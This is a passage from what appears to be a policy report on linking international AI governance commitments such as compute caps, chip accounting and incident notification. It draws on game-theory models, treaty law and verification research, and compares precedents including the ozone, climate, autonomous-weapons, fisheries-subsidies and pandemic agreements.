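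If governments can choose how strict each commitment is, they may have already made A as strict as they can enforce. They would then have no spare enforcement power and would have to relax A to make B stricter. Limão studied this with a model of two countries that set tariffs and taxes on polluting production. If the two policies are independent, meaning that changing one does not affect the benefit of changing the other, linking them only moves cooperation from one to the other. When tariffs are easier to enforce, linkage can lead to stricter environmental taxes but higher tariffs. The countries may still gain overall, but people who buy imports pay more.

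Limão also cites a laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason. Players who met in two markets cooperated more in one of them, and less in the other, than players who met in a single market.

Linkage creates additional cooperation when a state gains less from cheating on both commitments at once than from cheating on each separately, added together, and it can also do so when losing both hurts more than the two separate losses combined. Suppose A is a promise not to steal the other side's model weights and B is a compute cap. A state that has stolen a powerful model has less reason to train one secretly. If cheating on both therefore brought the state 15 instead of 18, the pair that failed in the table would hold, because the state would still lose 16 by cheating.

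Spagnolo calls issues like these substitutes, while Limão's condition is that the policies be "strategic complements". The terms sound contradictory because a government in Limão's model cheats by raising its tariff but lowering its environmental tax. In that model, the policies are strategic complements only if pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports have limited political influence.

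Some kinds of cheating make each other more profitable. Hidden chips, for example, make it easier to exceed a compute cap. An earlier version of Spagnolo's paper, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, concluded that linking such issues reduces the power to enforce them. The 2001 version withdraws most of that claim, because governments must deter cheating on both issues at once whether or not they link them.

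The later paper describes one exception, in which governments would do better to give each issue to an independent agency that would refuse to join in cheating on the others. A country's chip registry and its AI testing institute could perhaps be such agencies, but neither seems likely to defy its government on a matter of national security.

Spagnolo otherwise finds that a single grand agreement is best, and Limão finds that linkage never makes the countries worse off overall. These results differ from the failed pair in the table because governments in Limão's model can adjust each commitment. They could loosen B until cheating on it was worth no more than 12, and the pair would hold again. Governments cannot use this remedy if they misjudge the temptation to cheat or cannot agree on a looser cap.

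Both models also leave out some of the main drawbacks of linkage. Limão assumes that each government sees exactly what the other has done, and Spagnolo ignores the burden of running a more complex agreement. Their case for linkage is therefore strongest for commitments that are easy to observe.

Failures can also spread between domestic and international promises. *Linkage Politics*, an article that extends the same kind of repeated game, shows that if penalties connect the two, a broken promise at home can end cooperation abroad, and vice versa. If AI companies reported their training runs only because foreign competitors had to do the same, a breach abroad could end reporting at home.

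### What the law allows when one commitment fails

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government can respond to a material breach of a bilateral treaty by suspending all or part of it. The three conditions that Article 44 normally sets for separating clauses do not apply.

Article 60 gives the government a choice, which Spagnolo would call weak linkage. Under full linkage, the parties agree in advance to punish a breach of one commitment by ending cooperation on all of them. Article 60 does not apply when the commitments are in separate treaties, but other rules of international law might still let a state respond to a breach of one by withholding the other as a countermeasure, which must be temporary and proportionate.

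Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, apart from unjustified repudiation of the whole treaty, whether a breach is material depends on the importance of the provision violated. The definition does not mention the size of the violation, so a training run slightly above the cap might count as a material breach, while a long delay in filing a routine report might not. Negotiators can avoid disputes over what counts by listing breaches and their penalties in the treaty, since Article 60 does not override such clauses.

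The convention's procedure is slow by the standards of AI development. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, allow them at least three months to object. If one of them objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without a solution any party to the dispute can start conciliation. A developer could complete a large training run in that time. An AI treaty would probably need a faster procedure of its own.

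Under Article 45, a government also loses the right to rely on a breach in a later dispute if it knew about the breach and then accepted, in words or by its conduct, that the treaty would continue.

While a treaty is suspended, the parties must not obstruct its resumption. Termination frees them from future obligations but does not undo what they have already done. If state X had sold chips to state Y in return for inspections and Y then expelled the inspectors, X could stop further sales, but termination would not entitle it to get the chips back. X would be safer if it sold the chips in instalments.

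In some treaties, which may include one with a compute cap, a single breach radically changes every party's position. An early draft of the rule for such treaties, considered by the International Law Commission (1966), the UN body that prepared the convention, would have let any party except the one in breach suspend the treaty for itself or withdraw. The final text permits only suspension. Unless the treaty has a withdrawal clause, a state responding to a breach could therefore stop observing the cap but would remain a party, which would at least make it easier to resume.

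A commitment can also fail without a breach. Developers might find a way to train dangerous models with so little computation that a cap on it became useless. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to end or leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state would struggle to meet these conditions, because negotiators would expect rapid progress in AI and the discovery would make the cap pointless without changing what states had to do.

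If the argument succeeded, Article 44 would determine whether the state could drop the cap alone. It might well be able to drop a cap and keep a hotline, since the hotline would work as before and was probably not the reason the other side accepted the cap. Inspections exchanged for chips could not be separated, because each was an essential basis of consent to the other. The result can also depend on which commitment is dropped. Governments could still report large training runs after dropping the cap, but if they dropped reporting, they might have no way to check compliance with the cap.

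### Which AI commitments need others

Incident notification does not depend on any of the other seven candidate commitments. For example, two governments can warn each other about an accident without agreeing on how to count chips. But each government must learn about accidents at its own companies, which probably requires a domestic reporting law.

Shared testing methods can also work without other commitments. Researchers in each country can run the same tests on their own models, and their government learns something even if the other government never publishes its results. Relying on the other side's results is much harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors must know they are testing the right model, and that the test must measure the danger effectively without leaking either side's secrets. Some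 chips can run a test in a protected environment that accepts only code approved by both sides, but these protections may not withstand a well-resourced government.

A training compute cap needs the most support from other commitments. Scher and Thiergart propose checking it by locating the chips, excluding facilities that cannot support a large training run, and showing that the rest are not being used for one. For the last step, data centres would record what their chips had done, and inspectors would check whether the chips' unexplained time was long enough for a violation.

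A cap on training runs depends on chip accounting, because hidden chips could carry out a forbidden run even if a declared data centre kept perfect records. Suppose the declared data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If a forbidden run would take 5 million, the operator must account for more than 16.6 million, or about 77 per cent of the total, to show that no such run took place there. But 3,000 hidden chips elsewhere could supply nearly 6.5 million chip-hours in the same period, which is enough for the forbidden run.

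Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Selling chips to more countries would add to inspectors' work, because more governments would have to cooperate.

A cap on training computation also depends on the security of model weights, since a state that steals a powerful model does not need to train one. It probably also needs some limit on research. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years an unchanged cap would allow models that originally needed eight times the limit. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but smaller training runs are easier to hide. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, combines limits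 on training with limits on research.

Reporting of large training runs can begin without the other commitments, but the reports are then only as reliable as the governments and companies that make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing. Inspectors must first confirm that each declared model was produced as claimed and has the required properties. They must then account for the remaining computing time at known data centres and make sure there are no hidden ones.

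Chip accounting is useful even without a cap. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because relatively few companies make the chips. An accounting system must prevent smuggling, or the count will soon be wrong.

Chip sales do not technically require any of the other commitments, but a seller that wants to prevent military use needs some way to check where the chips are and how they are used. Baker and colleagues argue that such checks could replace export bans on whole countries. Chip accounting could therefore reduce the seller's loss from the trade and also help enforce a cap.

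Two states can promise human control over nuclear launches without making any of the other commitments, but compliance would be very hard to check. The methods that Baker and colleagues examine apply to thousands of chips running for months, while a military decision system might use only a few. Inspectors would probably need access to command systems, which no nuclear power is likely to grant.

The table lists these dependencies. Some entries draw on Baker and colleagues or on Scher and Thiergart, and the rest are the author's inference.

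| Commitment | Can it work alone? | What else it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Yes | Domestic reporting by companies | Author's inference |
| Shared testing methods | Yes | Secure access to models, if states want to check each other's results | Studies for the checks; otherwise author's inference |
| Security of model weights | Yes | None of the other seven | Author's inference |
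| Reporting of large training runs | Partly | Chip accounting, to find undeclared runs | Studies |
| Chip accounting | Yes | Physical access or secure chips, and control of smuggling | Studies for the needs; author's inference that it can work alone |
| Training compute cap | No | Reporting, chip accounting, inspection, secure weights and probably limits on research | Studies for reporting, accounting and inspection; otherwise author's inference |
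| Human control of military decisions | Yes, as a promise | Access to command systems, if states want to check it | Author's inference |
| Access to chips or benefits | Yes | Chip accounting, if the seller limits how buyers use the chips | Author's inference |

### How ready the checks are

Governments could start some forms of verification almost immediately. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this needs no new technology, but it requires governments to let foreign inspectors in.

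Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The researchers consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and point to precedents for all three, but are unsure how well any of them would work. The success of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

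The other three are technical, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress:

- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. This could give the most detailed evidence, but both sides would have to trust the chip's design and manufacture, and might have to replace insecure chips.
- Devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
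- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing a data centre had done. Inspectors would repeat part of the declared work on separate computers to see whether it matched. Both sides would have to trust those computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed would need years of research before anyone could use them. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one device, a secure processor attached to an existing AI chip, in less than two years. They also suggested a simpler option that needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

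Both research teams are fairly optimistic about what governments could eventually check. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, and Scher and Thiergart think that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. But Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement, and the paper by Baker and colleagues had not yet been peer-reviewed.

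Unreliable checks also weaken linked penalties. In the earlier example, if inspectors caught only half of violations, the expected loss from breaking the tied pair would fall from 16 to 8, which is less than the gain of 12. Deterrence requires at least a 75 per cent chance of detection for the pair, but only a one in three chance for A alone.

Two independent detection methods that each caught half of all violations would together catch 75 per cent. But if each also gave a false alarm in 4 per cent of years, at least one false alarm would occur in nearly 8 per cent of years, which is too often for the two linked commitments to last even if every violation were detected. If governments waited for both methods to agree before acting, they would nearly eliminate false alarms but catch only a quarter of violations. Until the methods improve, a government that made its incident hotline depend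 on compliance with a compute cap would risk losing a working hotline to enforce a cap it could not reliably check.

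## Treaty forms that let states accept parts separately

Several established treaty forms let a state accept some parts of an agreement and not others, so governments can put an incident hotline and a compute cap in the same legal system without requiring every state to accept both. These forms differ in how much a state must accept to join, and in whether a state that opposes an additional part can block the others from adopting it.

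| Form | What a state must accept | What it can leave out | Who can block the next part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with protocols | General duties and shared institutions | Any protocol | Depends on the voting rule |
| Menu of protocols | A minimum number of protocols | The remaining protocols | Any party, if new protocols need consensus |
| Options inside one text | The whole text | The option it did not choose | Nobody, because the options are already in the text |
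| Reservation | Everything it has not excluded | Provisions open to reservations | Other parties can object to the exclusion |
| Provisional application | The parts chosen for early use | The other parts, for the time being | States whose ratification the full treaty still needs |

### The ozone treaties

A framework convention sets general duties and institutions and leaves specific rules to later protocols, which states must accept separately. The best-known success concerns the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, governments were negotiating over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most spray-can uses, while the European Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity. Neither side gave way, so in March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention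 for the Protection of the Ozone Layer without any controls on CFCs and agreed to keep working on a protocol.

A state that ratified the Vienna Convention promised to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, cooperate on research and exchange information. It did not have to cut its use of any chemical. It could choose whether to ratify a protocol as well, but no state could join a protocol without joining the convention.

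Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required states to freeze their consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by 1999, and to freeze their consumption of three fire-fighting chemicals called halons. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas's study of whether AI needs a framework convention, notes that governments concluded the Vienna Convention on ozone and the protocol less than three years apart. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, about four months after the convention.

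Developing countries that consumed little of the chemicals per person could apply each control ten years later than other countries. Every country that qualified got the same grace period, whereas the Trade Facilitation Agreement lets each developing country choose many of its own dates.

States could legally join the Vienna Convention without joining the Montreal Protocol, but trade rules and money gave them strong reasons to accept both. From 1990, the protocol's members could not import the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined, and restrictions on exports followed. Members also set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for phasing out the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

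The parties can change the protocol by amendment or by adjustment. An amendment, which can add new chemicals, binds only the states that ratify it, so a state could remain in the original protocol and ignore the newer list. An adjustment changes the timetable for chemicals already on the list, and it binds every party six months after notification, without ratification. The parties must first try for consensus on an adjustment, but if they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. In practice they have adopted adjustments by consensus, though a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

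Adjustments let the parties to the Montreal Protocol move from halving CFCs to phasing them out without negotiating a new treaty. Amendments took longer, but every party eventually accepted the four from the 1990s. A fifth, from 2016, added chemicals that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

Governments could copy this distinction for AI. They might use adjustments to lower a compute cap as training methods improve, and amendments to add a new subject such as limits on research. But the United States Senate might be reluctant to approve a treaty that let other countries tighten the cap by vote, and China would probably object for the same reason.

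### The slower climate treaties

Governments used the same form for climate change but took far longer to agree on specific rules. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992 and in force since 1994, contained a general duty to limit emissions and only a loosely worded aim for rich countries to return theirs to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set binding targets for industrialized countries only and took effect in 2005.

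Part of this delay came from the protocol's condition for entry into force, which required 55 ratifications, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, decided in 2001 not to join. Russia had about 17 per cent, and the remaining industrialized countries had only 47 per cent. Russia could therefore keep the protocol out of force by itself, so the commitment was open to hold-up even though it was in a separate protocol. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the WTO.

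The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned binding national targets. Each party must submit a plan and update it every five years, but it chooses its own target and is not obliged to reach it. Letting each state set its own target gave governments terms that nearly all of them could accept, 23 years after they adopted the climate convention. The agreement took effect in less than a year.

Separate protocols limited the damage when a state left. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2012 but remained in the UN climate convention and kept its place in later negotiations. But a state that leaves the convention also automatically leaves the protocol.

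The comparison with ozone is weak evidence about the treaty form itself, because the problems were so different. A few companies made CFCs, and some were developing substitutes, whereas nearly every economy ran on fossil fuels. The voting rules also differed. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they decide these by consensus.

Frontier AI resembles the problem of ozone depletion in that few companies train the largest models and few make the chips. But what states would give up is closer to what they give up to limit climate change, because nobody has a substitute for a more capable model.

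### A menu of weapons protocols

A state can usually join a framework convention without accepting any specific rule. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980) is an exception. Its restrictions on weapons are almost all in separate protocols, and a state must accept at least two of these protocols to become a party.

The protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons now cover weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The United States accepted only the protocols on fragments and mines when it joined in 1995, then accepted the other three in 2009. Each protocol takes effect once 20 states have consented to it, so states that want a rule can adopt it without waiting for the others.

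Requiring a minimum number of commitments does not ensure that states accept any difficult ones. If an AI treaty offered the eight commitments discussed here and required any two, many governments would probably accept only incident notification and shared testing. The drafters could instead require at least one commitment from a harder group. The European Social Charter, a treaty on social and economic rights, uses such a rule. Under its 1996 version, a state must accept at least six of nine core articles, plus enough others to reach a total of 16 articles or 63 numbered paragraphs.

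### The talks on autonomous weapons

Letting states choose among protocols allows a state to refuse an existing one, but it does not help other states create a new one. The convention's members decide by consensus, and their talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have operated under that rule from the start.

Experts first met informally in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 the members set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts could therefore discuss the rules without first settling whether they would be binding. The group was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and it adopted its final report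 on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations in New York for negotiations on an instrument. Five voted against and nine, including China, abstained. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rule book. On the opening day, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and civil society groups join the debate. Without agreement on their participation, the conference could not adopt an agenda, and the formal session stopped before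 noon.

The talks ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker mandate. The group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on *The Guardian*, adds that states must again work "by consensus". Any party can therefore block a protocol in 2028 too.

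Supporters can claim some progress because the new mandate covers the instrument itself, not only elements of one as before. One diplomat who attended said military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility" (Emma Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

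About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. If all the supporters were among the convention's 128 parties, they made up well over two thirds, enough to adjust the Montreal Protocol. Consensus is much harder to reach. If each of 128 parties independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all would accept it only 28 per cent of the time.

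Russia would not have had to join a new protocol, and it had accepted the existing ones under rules that let it choose. But a government may want to block a protocol it never intends to join, because the protocol could make its weapons look illegitimate or discourage other countries from buying them. The right to opt out of part of a treaty therefore does not remove a state's reason to veto that part. Negotiators who want commitments to be severable need to make them severable at adoption as well as at ratification.

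States that cannot reach consensus in one forum can negotiate a treaty outside it. They did so for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and some observers now recommend the same for autonomous weapons. The two bans took effect quickly, but the United States, Russia and China did not join either. An AI treaty negotiated this way would have the same weakness if it included a compute cap.

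### Options inside a single text

Governments can also write the choice into a single treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of European states, separate from the European Union, did this in its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Under Article 3, it must also address risks from other private companies. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it announces its choice in a declaration.

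The declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* differ considerably in how they treat private companies. Norway says it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The European Union says it will do so through its existing AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures without specifying them. Private companies build almost all frontier AI systems, so this choice largely determines what the convention requires for those systems.

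Villalobos and Maas list private actors among the convention's exceptions, along with national security, defence and pre-deployment activities. "Exception" is a little too strong for private actors, because parties must still take appropriate measures to address them. But a government that wanted to do very little could probably defend a weak measure as appropriate.

These options have not produced quick ratification. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention enters into force at least three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. Even if four more countries had ratified by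 the end of October, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based partly on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests some reasons. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic rules, but a government gets credit for supporting the convention as soon as it signs. Once the convention entered into force, the parties would also meet regularly to interpret it and monitor how governments carried it out. These meetings may make a vague text more demanding, so some governments may see an advantage in waiting.

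### Partial consent and reservations

The weapons convention can let states accept some parts and not others because Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows partial consent where a treaty permits it. If a treaty offers a choice between differing provisions, the article also requires a state to make clear which ones it accepts. Under an AI treaty that offered such a choice, a government could not ratify first and decide later whether it had accepted chip accounting.

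A state that makes a reservation accepts everything in the treaty except what it excludes. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object. When the United States accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use them near civilians if it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than other weapons. Many European governments objected, but the United States still became a party.

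Reservations are normally reciprocal. If a government accepted a duty to report large training runs but excluded its military data centres, another party could exclude its own military data centres when reporting to that government. This gives a state some reason to keep its reservations narrow, unless it gains more from its own secrecy than it loses from its rivals'.

Reservations work poorly in an agreement between two states. If the United States ratified an AI treaty with China subject to a reservation, it would in effect be proposing a different treaty, which would take effect only if China accepted the change. Negotiators of treaties with more parties can ban reservations, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. A compute cap would probably need such a ban, because a state that excluded one class of data centres from the cap could move its training there.

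### Provisional application

When states provisionally apply parts of a treaty under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, those parts are legally binding even before the treaty enters into force for them, unless the states agree otherwise. However, some countries' constitutions limit what a government can accept this way without its legislature's approval.

States can apply parts of a treaty provisionally for decades. Governments provisionally applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade treaty that preceded the WTO, from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in the 1990s. They lowered tariffs under it during that time, although it never fully entered into force. They had to respect the tariff limits they had agreed to, but could keep existing laws that conflicted with many of the other rules.

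A state can normally end provisional application of a treaty easily, but negotiators can make this harder. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009 without ratifying it. In 2014, arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaking the treaty. The treaty also protected existing investments for 20 years after a signatory ended provisional application.

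States that exchange confidential test results while applying an AI treaty provisionally could agree to keep those results secret for ten years, even if one of them later withdraws. Without such a clause, a government might hesitate to share anything before the treaty is fully in force. But the clause could also deter governments from applying the treaty provisionally.

### Whether looser terms bring in more states

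All these forms are based on the assumption that states are more likely to join if they can accept less. The ozone grace period and the Paris Agreement resemble Gilligan's model, in which members can set their policies at different levels. But the model describes what states would agree to under its assumptions and does not measure how many states joined real treaties.

Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, using data on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They looked separately at features such as how specific a treaty's obligations were, how it provided for monitoring and enforcement, and whether it offered assistance, because they objected to treating a treaty as simply deep or shallow.

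Fewer states joined treaties with more specific obligations, as the usual argument predicts, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not seem to deter states. Treaties that offered help, such as money or technology, attracted substantially more members, and those with procedures for settling disputes also tended to attract more. The researchers concluded that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get wide participation.

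For AI, these results support keeping some obligations general at first and including access to chips or benefits, but they do not support omitting verification merely to attract members. The results should be applied with some caution. Monitoring in environmental treaties mostly means that governments report on themselves, which is much easier to accept than foreign inspectors in a data centre. Negotiators may also have included monitoring mainly where they already expected states to tolerate it. Finally, the study counted how many states joined, not how much they changed their behaviour afterwards.

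### A framework convention for AI

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most practical treaty form for AI. They compare it with a piecemeal approach, in which governments negotiate separate treaties on single issues and set up no process for adding to them. Singapore has proposed a framework convention for AI at the United Nations.

Their main political argument is that the piecemeal approach could divide the world into two camps. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety rules that protected their lead, while China organized a rival treaty, with more emphasis on sharing benefits, for countries that felt excluded. A framework convention could include general commitments on both safety and benefits and leave the details to protocols. It would also guarantee states a place in later negotiations, which could make them more willing to join before they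 know what the protocols will contain.

They also argue that waiting can produce better rules. Governments do not yet know what AI systems will be able to do or which safeguards will work. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so specific rules written in a hurry could stay in force for decades after they stop being useful. General duties would still set a minimum, and governments could pass stricter laws at home.

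Villalobos and Maas accept that a vague convention could be ineffective, and propose a hybrid with specific, binding rules on subjects where states already agree and general duties elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, with detailed rules on transport and a later protocol on who pays for damage. For AI, they suggest immediately prohibiting some systems, such as highly advanced ones that might be misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) or that people could very easily misuse.

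States probably don't agree on those prohibitions. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in which governments supported "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for those words without accepting a limit on any particular system. In the vote on autonomous weapons, support from 163 states failed to secure a negotiating mandate a month later, because some of the states that build the weapons disagreed. Incident notification and shared testing methods would be safer subjects for the specific part of a hybrid.

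Another remedy is to have an international institution check compliance from the beginning. If governments will not accept a full system, the convention could create a basic one, which regular meetings of the parties could develop without a new protocol and another round of ratification. States might still have a veto, depending on how those meetings made decisions. The parties to the climate convention have gone a long time without settling how they make theirs.

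The convention could also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. That would give the meetings an agenda and make it more embarrassing to do nothing. But the parties would be obliged only to negotiate, so a government could attend every session and still reject the result.

Villalobos and Maas would make access to markets or to certain benefits of AI depend on compliance with the treaty. The ozone agreements support this approach, since trade restrictions and a fund helped persuade states to join. But such a condition would tie together commitments that the framework had kept separate. If a state could buy advanced chips only after accepting every protocol, the protocols would be optional mainly for states that did not need the chips.

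The most serious objection is that frameworks let governments postpone the hard rules, and Villalobos and Maas state it themselves. They cite the international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework because they are already at a stalemate, so negotiating protocols with specific obligations will be difficult too. A government that has accepted only a general duty to take "measures" may also do the minimum and claim that it has complied.

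Protocols have also been slow to take effect outside climate policy. The two best-known protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity, on genetically modified organisms and on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, entered into force 10 and 21 years after the convention. If an AI framework took effect in 2028, its first binding protocol would follow in 2039 at Kyoto's pace, or within months at the pace of the ozone treaties.

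Ozone negotiators argued over specific controls before they adopted the convention, and they resumed those negotiations soon afterwards with 1987 as the target. Governments could gain the same advantage for an AI framework by starting to draft its first protocol before they sign the framework. They would then know which rules were in dispute and who opposed them.

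## Clauses that tie an early agreement to unfinished parts

Governments that put part of a deal into effect early can't be sure the rest will follow, so some have added a clause or declaration that makes the early part depend on the unfinished one. They have tried an expiry date for an agreement on fishing subsidies, a bar on signing for one on pandemics, and a declared right to leave for one on nuclear weapons.

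### The fisheries subsidies agreement

WTO members began negotiating limits on fishing subsidies in 2001, as part of the Doha Round, and in June 2022 they adopted the parts they could agree on. The agreement bans subsidies to vessels engaged in illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing. It also bans most subsidies for fishing overfished stocks, and those for fishing in areas of the high seas that no regional body manages. Members left out the broader category of subsidies that help fleets grow too large, such as those for fuel and shipbuilding.

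Ministers told negotiators to continue towards "a comprehensive agreement" on fisheries subsidies, according to the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023). Under Article 12 of the WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, if members have not adopted "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of the agreement's entry into force, it "shall stand immediately terminated" unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, so the deadline is September 2029.

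The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said the clause was meant to "maintain the momentum towards a more ambitious agreement". South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), a policy brief from an organization of developing countries, calls the clause unprecedented and a sign of the agreement's fragility.

The clause puts pressure on governments that value the existing bans. A coastal state that loses fish to illegal fleets has to help finish the second agreement or risk losing the first. A government that cares little about the bans faces no such pressure but can still block the second agreement, because members decide by consensus. Indonesia, the world's second-largest fishing nation, has not ratified the 2022 agreement but takes part in the talks on the next one. According to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026),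 42 members, a quarter of the total, are in the same position and account for almost 20 per cent of the global sea catch.

India, Indonesia and the United States all oppose the current draft of the second agreement. In SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies* (2026), Mark Godfrey reports that India and Indonesia want assurances for small-scale fishers, while American priorities have changed under President Trump. The Maritime Executive's op-ed *Three Countries Could Scuttle WTO's Fishing-Subsidy Limit Agreement* warns that the three could undo many of the first agreement's benefits by stalling. They object to the new rules and need not want the existing bans to end, but the expiry clause makes their consent matter more to everyone else.

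Members came close to consensus on the second agreement in February 2024, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *3 core elements could help improve historic fishing deal* (2026). The talks had stalled by mid-2025 and stopped for about a year. In March 2026, after some bargaining, ministers agreed to continue them and aim for recommendations to their next conference, probably in 2028. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reports that Indonesia insisted on registering its concerns about a conflict with the law of the sea, and got its statement circulated as an official conference document.

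The new chair, Ambassador Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, then planned three weeks of discussion. "This is not the moment for decision-making," he said in July in a WTO statement carried by EIN Presswire (2026). The second of these weeks ended on 6 November 2026, and full negotiations are due to resume in 2027. Members have therefore spent more than one of their four years without full negotiations, so the deadline has done little to speed up the talks so far.

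Members are meanwhile putting the first agreement into practice. In October 2026 they held their first review of notifications under it, covering 34, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). But some of the agreement's other dates fit badly with its expiry clause. Until September 2027, members cannot use two of the main bans to challenge developing countries' subsidies for fishing in their own waters, so the full rules could apply to everyone for only two years before they lapse. The first review of whether the agreement needs changes is due by September 2030, a year after the agreement may have ended. A government with little money might reasonably put off building new reporting systems until it knows whether the agreement will survive.

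### The missing annex to the pandemic agreement

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025, after three years of negotiation. The committee vote was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* (2025). Governments had not agreed on one central part, the system for sharing pathogens and benefits, and left its details to an annex. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them.

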